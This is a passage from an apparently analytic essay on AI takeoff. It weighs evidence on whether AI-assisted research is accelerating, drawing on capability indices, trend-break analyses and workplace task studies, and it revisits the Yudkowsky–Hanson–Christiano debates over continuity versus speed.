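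AI's contribution to AI research is not enough to show that a takeoff has begun. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in some way, and they reserve "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up even when people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. They also reject I. J. Good's inference that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even fully automated research could slow down if each discovery made the next one sufficiently harder.

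### The estimate of September 2026

For their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI and the compute for experiments into a single quantity called research effort. The condition for acceleration becomes

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{\text{AI to effort}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{methods to AI}} > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to one estimate from 2024, efficiency triples each year, which is equivalent to about 110 improvements of 1%, or two a week. Staff and computing capacity also seem to have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$.

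To estimate how much better methods improve AI, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). They assume that better methods raise the score just as extra compute does. With a return of 1, the condition requires the remaining elasticity to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. So each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

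To see how close AI developers are, Cunningham and colleagues looked at Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a survey from 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point:

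$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

On these figures, the core loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and some of its errors make the result too high while others make it too low. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only engineers' own work, and much of AI research is running experiments, which faster engineers speed up only in part. Both points suggest a true figure below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point gained has probably helped more with newer models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

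The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every kind of improvement in method. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would exceed it. But effort may also be growing faster, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

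Because the answer flips so easily, I read the result as evidence that the loop is within about a factor of two of the threshold, and as weaker evidence about which side it is on.

### What Google DeepMind has reported

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of research and development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, while people remained involved. But it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", that is, of the whole process. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

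A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve later AI systems.

Much of the conflict goes away if Kavukcuoglu meant self-improvement in this broad sense. In the example with a total elasticity of 0.8, AI contributes to every later model, but growth still fades. Similarly, a tool that makes every project 20% faster speeds up progress without making it accelerate further. A disagreement about degree remains, since a major factor should noticeably affect the whole process.

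The faster release schedule that the article mentions is weak evidence of faster progress. If a company releases models twice as often and each improves half as much, AI improves at the same rate as before. It would be more useful to measure how much longer the same research takes without AI, preferably in experiments that assign the AI tools at random. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University research centre's report on a July 2025 workshop, concluded that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. It warned that an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

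### Harder ideas, scarce compute and tasks for people

The most familiar reason to expect growth to fade is that ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as a direct elasticity well below 1, and cite similar results for software and AI methods when no other feedback loop is operating.

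However, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if research capacity grows faster than the work required. In the example with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, 1% improvements come four times as often after the first thousandfold gain. This could happen even if each one took eight times as much work as before, as long as research capacity had grown 32-fold.

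An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, shows how quickly AI can use up the easy ideas. In the experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in an appendix, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already worked hard to optimise. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer agents may get further. Still, if spending more on automated researchers soon stops producing results, this part of the loop contributes little.

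Scarce compute could weaken the loop because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might have far more ideas than they could test. It is still unclear whether extra researchers can make up for missing compute, for instance by designing smaller and more informative experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, but their findings were inconclusive.

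The other problem is that some methods pay off only at large scale, as the Transformer seems to have done. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula for capability $C$ in which $T$ is training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T$ fixed at 100, raising $A$ from 1 to 100 makes AI a hundred times as capable. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until developers get more compute. Cunningham and colleagues themselves reply that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute kept growing, and that if it stopped growing, they or their AI systems could look for methods that make better use of the compute they have. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

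Tasks that only people can do set a simpler limit. Suppose such tasks take up 10% of the time in a research project, and AI does everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes $0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19$ of its former time, so it goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast. Automating half of the remaining human work would raise that limit to twenty times.

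Something similar is already happening in other sciences, where AI has made one stage of research easier and moved the bottleneck to a later one. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output.

Automating all the work wouldn't remove every delay, because some steps have to wait for others. A researcher who needs the result of one training run to design the next can't run both at once, however many assistants are available. Philip Trammell argues in a July 2026 Epoch AI report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

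Because these limits can tighten as AI improves, an elasticity above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", since AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%. Even infinite efficiency would cut it by only 50%, so the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the first stage too. A spurt also ends when a method nears its limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

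A spurt could also be limited to certain abilities. AI that is very good at optimising code and algorithms may improve quickly at those tasks, where it can easily check its own results, while its judgment in messier work improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be a fast takeoff measured by programming skill, but might barely affect economic output. They allow, however, that a narrow system could discover methods that help everywhere.

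### Passing the threshold without a jump

The elasticity can also rise. In the earlier example, where the total was 0.8, making AI 1% more capable sped up research by 0.2%. If that figure rises to 0.4%, the core loop contributes 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the total becomes 1.2.

A single innovation might push the total past 1, such as a method that lets AI run experiments for weeks without supervision. Forty small ones that each added 0.01 could do the same. They might be better tools for finding bugs, reading old results or deciding which experiments to stop early. If the total started at 0.8, the twentieth would bring it to exactly 1 and the twenty-first would push it past, but neither would need to be larger or cleverer than the rest. A new feedback loop could also push the total past 1. For example, if AI companies start spending their growing revenue on more chips, that loop adds to the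 total even if research methods stay the same.

None of this requires a jump in the level of AI. Suppose the elasticity changes from 0.8 to 1.2 on a day when AI is at level 1 and growing at 0.7 a year. The level and the growth rate are the same just before and just after the change, but from then on growth speeds up instead of slowing down.

| Years after the change | Level if $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.8 | Level if $\varepsilon$ rises to 1.2 |
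|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 410 |

After a year, the two paths differ by about 10%, which noisy measurements could easily hide. After five years, one is almost thirty times as high as the other. If the change also made current research faster, say by halving the time each experiment takes, the curve would immediately become steeper, but its level still wouldn't jump.

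The usual ways of measuring innovations could miss an innovation that speeds up the discovery of others. A tool that helps AI choose better experiments may not reduce the compute needed to train any given model, in which case its compute-equivalent gain is zero. A list of innovations ranked by size would include the 1% improvements that researchers later find with the tool, but leave out the tool itself.

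## What measurements of AI progress show about each claim

Outsiders can see which models developers release, when they release them, and how the models do on tests, but they rarely see the tools that help a laboratory choose its experiments. Release dates and test scores are enough to check whether scores have left their earlier trend and how fast they are rising. This evidence shows much less about lumpiness, because a test score measures a whole model rather than the separate changes that went into it.

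### From single tests to an index

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every part of it and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Nobody can express this apparently enormous jump in years of earlier progress, because the formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, and there is no such rate when every model scores about zero.

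An index gets around this by combining tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the difficulty of the test, and $\alpha$ determines how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

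On a test that follows this equation, steady progress in capability produces an S-shaped curve of scores. If capability rises in four equal steps and the score goes from 1% to 70%, the scores in between are about 4%, 13% and 38%. More than four fifths of the gain comes in the last two steps. This resembles the effect of pass-or-fail scoring, although this test gives partial credit. So the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that models became able to do something new within eight months, but they are poor evidence of a jump in overall capability.

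One weakness of the index is that it assumes a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues concede is not really true. Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicted on a programming test and worse on one that included images. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Another weakness is that the difficulty of the newest tests is uncertain, since few models have done well enough on them to show where the curve turns upward.

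Whether progress looks steady also depends on the unit. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that a constant yearly rise in capability corresponded to a 7.6-fold yearly rise in the time horizon. People who disagree about whether recent progress is linear or exponential may therefore be describing the same models in different units.

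### The break of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for a change of pace: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50% success, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the programming test WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and one allowed a break wherever the data favoured it. The other five, including a hyperbola, bent upwards smoothly.

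Epoch AI judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, and recorded the error. Then it added one more observation and repeated this. It also ran versions of this test that used the best score available on each day, because a period with more releases could otherwise look like one of faster progress.

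On three of the four measures, the separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain over the earlier line, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. This is evidence about continuity and speed, at least in mathematics and programming, which most of the tests cover. Developers have worked especially hard on these subjects, where a computer can check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

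Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI updated the main index's trends in September 2026. The record score had risen by about 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The trend line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of them, and the line for earlier models stood at about 132.6 on that date. The gap of 4.7 points is a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, which is tiny by AI Impacts' standards.

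By June 2026 the new line had reached 162, while the old one would have reached about 144. Roughly three quarters of that gap came from the faster rate and a quarter from the initial jump. The change was hard to see in the first release. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, inside the 90% range of about 127 to 138 that Epoch AI calculates for the next model on the old line. The full o1, released three months later, scored 142.7, clearly above that range.

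The existence of the jump is less certain than these figures suggest. The two lines meet in about February 2024 when extended backwards, so someone who assumes that the trend can change slope but not jump will date the acceleration to well before o1. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put a 90% speed-up in April 2024, though it put a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon in October. If progress sped up in April, the release of reasoning models can't have started it.

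### Why the curve cannot identify the cause

Several of the smooth accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year for a year and a half, then by 14 points a year for another year and a half. Its total gain is 30 points. Now compare it with a smooth curve that has no break anywhere:

$$y = 2t + \tfrac{8}{3}t^2$$

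The broken line describes a sudden change followed by a constant rate, while the smooth curve describes a rate that keeps rising. Over the three years, they never differ by more than 1.5 points, which is about half the uncertainty in a single model's score, so the past data hardly distinguish between them. Two years later, however, the broken line has reached 58 and the smooth curve about 77.

Better forecasting doesn't entirely solve this problem. Epoch AI tested the curves on later data, but it chose the candidates in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived and done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to plan a separate line for them.

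Epoch AI points out that several changes that might explain the break came within a few months of each other. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. They also let models use more compute while answering, and models began to write out their reasoning first. Because these changes came so close together, a curve of scores over time can't show how much each contributed. The break therefore doesn't prove that one innovation, reasoning, supplied most of the later progress.

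In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then held the record for a while. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Many people attribute this to AI agents that help with AI development, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. The scores fit either explanation. A method that spreads between companies would speed up each of them once, whereas a strengthening feedback loop could keep speeding them up.

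A total can grow at an increasing rate even when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 80% of the combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold each year, while Anthropic starts with the rest and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue then grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, only because Anthropic's share of the total rises each year.

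### One release in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, this five-point step is a little over four months of progress. The size of the jump, as distinct from the step, depends on what score we expected by then.

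| Baseline | Expected score on 9 November | Excess | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's 169, plus two months at 14 points a year | 171.3 | 2.7 | About 2 months |
| Line for reasoning models, extended | 167.9 | 6.1 | About 5 months |
| Line for earlier models, extended | 146.4 | 27.6 | Over 4 years |

The two-month gap between releases in the first row is an assumption made for illustration. The last row mostly counts the 2024 change of slope a second time, so it provides little information about this release. The middle row is the most useful because Epoch AI fitted that line to data from before the release. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record on that date was about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range.

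Published scores also change. Astra's first published score was 166, and subtracting it from 174 gives a step of eight points, or almost seven months of progress. But Epoch AI changed its statistical method between those two scores. Bogaart and colleagues say the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Even so, an analyst measuring a step of five points shouldn't mix scores from before and after a revision.

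Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's growing contribution to AI research could speed up progress, but that Fable's score is only one data point. Results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, support their caution. Todd reported that Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index. When outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, it was roughly on trend. As a reader pointed out in reply, both comparisons used Anthropic's data. The difference was that the first compared Mythos only with other Anthropic models, while the second also included models from OpenAI and Google.

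Todd listed four possible explanations for a result like this. First, it could be a fluke or Anthropic catching up. Second, the company could have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep repeating. Third, AI could be learning general skills that make longer tasks progressively easier. Fourth, AI could be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd considered the first two most plausible and suggested checking whether the next big releases also beat the trend. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above the line. No other scored model beat that record before September, and by then the line had risen to 165.

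Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has roughly matched Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the index. A second high score makes a fluke less likely and suggests that Anthropic isn't far ahead of its rivals. It can't show whether progress has sped up, because a tie in the same month doesn't raise the record. If the rate has stayed at 14 points a year, the trend line will reach 174 in about five months. A record well above 174 by spring 2027 would be much better evidence of faster progress.

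### Thousands of workplace tasks

Indices of this kind rely heavily on tests with definite answers. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026, revised July), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues instead asked experienced workers to judge AI on ordinary tasks. They took 6,648 job tasks from a US government list and had 41 language models attempt 12,078 examples. Workers in the relevant occupations gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. By that standard, the models succeeded 60% of the time.

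Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave or a rising tide. In a crashing wave, models almost always succeed at tasks shorter than some length and almost always fail at longer ones, so a small improvement suddenly brings a group of tasks within reach. In a rising tide, success improves a little on tasks of every length. To tell which is closer to the truth, they estimated how the odds of success change with the time $T$ that a person needs for the task:

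$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - 0.27\,\log_{10} T$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $a$ is a constant. The slope is shallow, so a tenfold increase in task length lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data, which consist mainly of software and research tasks, and found a steeper slope of −1.08. At that slope, the same increase would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

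They doubt that errors in workers' time estimates explain the difference, because the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5. The kind of work probably explains more of it. A program with a subtle bug fails, while a slightly clumsy letter to a customer may still be good enough. The slope also varied among occupations, and in about half of them it was indistinguishable from zero.

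A flat slope shows that models' abilities are broad, but not that they improve gradually. Suppose one new model raised the log-odds of success, the left side of the equation, by 3 on every task. The slope would stay the same, but success on a task that models used to complete 60% of the time would rise to 97%. Better evidence of gradual progress is that success rose at a fairly steady pace from quarter to quarter, though the record runs only from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The steady rise makes a huge jump in those months unlikely, but the period is too short to show much about how often jumps happen.

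On speed, the study gives two very different impressions. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds extremely fast. On tasks of a fixed length, though, the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures come from the same estimates. When success hardly depends on length, a small improvement is enough to make much longer tasks reach the old success rate. The following calculation applies the same doubling time to both slopes, starting from 60% success:

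| Slope | Yearly rise in log-odds | Success after 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 0.36 | 70% |
| −1.08 | 1.44 | 90% |

Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. For work better than an average employee's, the doubling time was shorter (1.6 months), but the failure rate took longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years).

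Mertens and colleagues warn that gradual progress can still be fast. If the recent pace continues, they expect leading models to complete most of these text-based tasks at a minimally acceptable level with 88 to 97% success by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because compute may not keep growing as it has. Workers would have several years to see the change coming, but few text-based tasks to switch to.

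The tasks were easier to delegate to AI than most real work. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or asking a colleague. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time. Hong reports a harder trial, in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

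### What outsiders cannot measure

Public scores depend on when companies release models, so they can hide gradual progress inside a company, or a sudden advance if the company releases weaker versions first. Epoch AI had no official score for Mythos when Todd wrote about it, so the debate over whether progress had accelerated depended on a conversion of Anthropic's figures.

Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle to measuring lumpiness. Gundlach and colleagues could remove one component at a time because researchers had published how those components work. Nobody outside a company can do this with an unpublished training recipe. Company employees could describe the changes, but without the experiments outsiders would have to trust their account of how much each change mattered.

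Tests also stop being informative when models become too good for them. Todd estimated that Mythos had a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success, but the longest task in METR's collection took 30 hours. Beyond 30 hours, the estimate depends on the relation between capability and task length still holding.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such extrapolations with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the time horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap probably arises because office work is messier than test problems, rather than because the trend itself has failed. But a forecast of how soon AI can take over research needs the time horizon for real research, which, on Naam's figures, the public tests could overstate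 by a factor of more than thirty.

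## Takeoff arguments that slide from one claim to another

The best-known arguments about takeoff were made before any index of AI capability existed, so they relied on single striking results, analogies with nuclear physics and human evolution, and the history of economic growth. Some of this evidence is good, but people often use evidence about one claim to support a different one.

### AlphaGo Zero and the size of innovations

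In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. Earlier versions had started from records of human games and used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero needed only one network and four of Google's specialised chips. After three days it was better than any person, and it became the strongest version yet.

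Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. Hanson had doubted that an AI's basic design matters much compared with accumulated knowledge of each subject, yet AlphaGo Zero played better without the centuries of human knowledge about Go. Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far out of reach within about two years. He had based most of his 2008 argument on self-improvement, but AlphaGo Zero's progress looked like a foom even though it involved no self-improvement of that kind.

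The two-year climb is evidence about speed in one game, but it doesn't show how many innovations were needed. The loss of all that human knowledge bears more directly on lumpiness, since one simple method replaced many separate pieces of expertise. But a simple method can still be the product of many small advances. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano about takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky himself said that the original AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI, if we count all the standard techniques it relied on, and that it still broke the trend in Go. On that account, progress in Go jumped without a large innovation.

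Whether AlphaGo was even a jump depends on the forecast it is compared with. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years after the book came out. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs to predict superhuman play within four years, which was only a year off. DeepMind also had far more staff and hardware than the small teams behind the earlier trend.

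Hanson's reply, described earlier, was that one big earthquake is weak evidence about the usual size of earthquakes. Some invented numbers show when this is right. Suppose 1% of AI advances are large if AI resembles other fields, and 5% are large if AI is unusually lumpy. Out of a hundred advances, the chance of at least one large one is about 63% in the first case and 99% in the second. Finding one therefore favours the lumpy view by a factor of only about 1.6:

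$$\frac{1 - 0.95^{100}}{1 - 0.99^{100}} \approx \frac{0.994}{0.634} \approx 1.6$$

This calculation applies to AlphaGo Zero because people picked it for being impressive. An advance that somebody chose before knowing its size would be better evidence. If it turned out to be large, it would favour the lumpy view by a factor of five, and two such advances would favour it by a factor of 25. Hanson accepted the general point, writing that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

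Hanson also doubted that a Go program could reveal much about AI capable of work across the whole economy. Computer science already had simple general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero might be one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson gave the citation test as one answer, and in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts he added that he could be moved by examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system, and especially by evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates. If the estimates for the Transformer hold up, it is an example of such an innovation, and it should make him expect lumpier progress, but not necessarily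 faster progress.

### From self-improvement to a jump

Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that an AI able to rewrite its own methods would either peter out or take off. Many people have since cited self-improvement as a main reason to expect a jump in capability.

The feedback argument supports a conditional claim about speed. If AI could do everything human researchers do, and run faster and in many copies, it would probably improve very quickly. Current AI improves more slowly than that, so the rate must rise somewhere between the two. But it could rise gradually, because AI that is worse than human researchers can still help them a little. The feedback equation given earlier produces ever-faster growth without any jump. To get a jump, we have to add a threshold at which AI goes from contributing almost nothing to its own improvement to contributing a great deal.

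The gradual version can also be quicker overall. Suppose three stages of research remain before AI can speed up research tenfold, and each would take people ten years without help. If AI is useless for research until the end, the three stages take 30 years. If it speeds up the first stage by a factor of 1.1, the second by 1.5 and the third by 3, they take about 19 years, so the more gradual path reaches the tenfold speedup about 11 years sooner.

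One of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect a threshold concerns how companies use their AI. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagined a laboratory whose AI helps in a small way with a dozen experiments. The next version is good enough for the laboratory to use it on the AI's own design. The staff, excited by the result, give it ten times as much computing power, and within a few more rounds it becomes deeply general. The AI's ability might rise fairly smoothly at first, while how people use it changes suddenly. Yudkowsky presented this as a story that nobody had ruled out, not as his prediction. The story fits the present less well than it fitted 2021, since AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code.

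His other reason is human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Relatively few genetic changes produced minds that could eventually build nuclear power plants, although natural selection had never favored anyone for building them. So for some mind designs, a small change can bring a very wide range of abilities.

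Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly when something else changes. But AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so they should find the intermediate versions that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano was setting aside the one known case because its circumstances were different, then going back to assuming that progress is smooth by default.

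The comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence for a threshold than the feedback loop is, and it would matter even if AI never improved itself. If Yudkowsky is right about the genes, the comparison also suggests that the decisive innovation could be small. But it's a single case, and we can infer little from it about how long the change would take. AI developers might get from the equivalent of a chimpanzee to the equivalent of a person in a week or in ten years.

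### Small innovations and slow change

People make the opposite mistake when they infer from small innovations that AI will change the world slowly. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson in a podcast, saying Hanson thought AI must go very slowly because it has to duplicate all the work of human civilisation. Hanson quoted the remark in a 2018 post that began by rejecting the conclusion. As in 2008, he expected change to be rapid once AI could replace almost all human workers, but to be spread across the world.

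The misreading is understandable, because Hanson has also estimated that human-level AI could take centuries at past rates of progress. But that estimate concerns the time before takeoff begins, so it is compatible with his expectation that the economy will double every few weeks or months during takeoff.

Hanson uses his evidence about small innovations to argue against concentration, since no single small discovery can put one team far ahead. But a team could get far ahead by finding many small ones and keeping them secret. Suppose one company finds 120 improvements of 1% each year and its rival finds 100. They stay level if both publish everything, but if neither publishes anything, the first company is 60 improvements ahead after three years, and its AI is about 1.8 times as good.

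So the argument also depends on small innovations spreading. In *How Different AGI Software* (2017), Hanson acknowledged that a small team can often innovate well in one product while sharing little with its competitors. But he thought most innovation comes from detailed practice rather than targeted research, which would make it hard for one team to supply most of it. This reply is reasonable if thousands of firms do the practice, but weaker if most of it happens in the few companies that train the leading models.

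### What "slow takeoff" means

Much of the confusion between continuity and speed comes from the phrase "slow takeoff", to which Christiano gave an unusual meaning. In a slow takeoff, as he defines it, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes this definition and tests it against history.

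This criterion doesn't measure how long we have to wait for takeoff, or how long takeoff lasts. It compares successive rates of growth. Here are two invented paths for the world economy:

| Length of successive doublings | Christiano's term | First one-year doubling begins |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2 and 1 years | Slow | After 14 years |
| 20, 5 and 1 years | Fast | After 25 years |

On the second path, output grows by only about 74% in any four years of the five-year doubling, so there is no four-year doubling before the one-year doubling. The level of output doesn't jump on either path, and the "fast" path reaches the one-year doubling eleven years later than the slow one. The warning time is also similar. Growth quick enough to double output within five years begins six years before the one-year doubling on the slow path and five years before it on the fast path.

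Perfectly regular progress in AI can count as either a slow or a fast takeoff. Suppose people's output stays constant and AI's output adds to it. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do. Total output will have grown by a factor of 1.98 over the previous four years, which is almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast. If AI's output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces a third as much as people do, and total output will have grown by only 33% over the previous four years. That counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI's output grew at a constant rate throughout.

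Fast takeoffs in this sense are historically rare, and AI Impacts found only two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within four thousand years. Another fast takeoff probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. Estimates for such early periods are sparse. The Industrial Revolution counts as a slow takeoff, so the term can cover very large changes.

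In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) objected to the term "slow takeoff". Raemon had long assumed that it meant a takeoff that took more calendar time, and worried that policymakers would make the same mistake. The post proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson also considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer, and compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but too steep to ski. Davidson forecast that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

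Raemon weakly expected smooth takeoffs to be quicker in calendar time, because developers would start using AI to improve AI earlier. The example with three stages of research has this property. Christiano had argued earlier, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more, and sooner.

Yudkowsky objected, in his reply in Yudkowsky and Christiano, that this is true only if we hold fixed the date when superintelligence becomes possible. He argued that this date depends on how AI's abilities grow, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. The shape of a takeoff doesn't determine its date unless we also assume how much work remains. The example assumed that both paths needed 30 years' worth of human research. If the gradual path needed 60, it would take about 38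 years even with AI's help, and the sudden path would arrive first.

### World output as a measure

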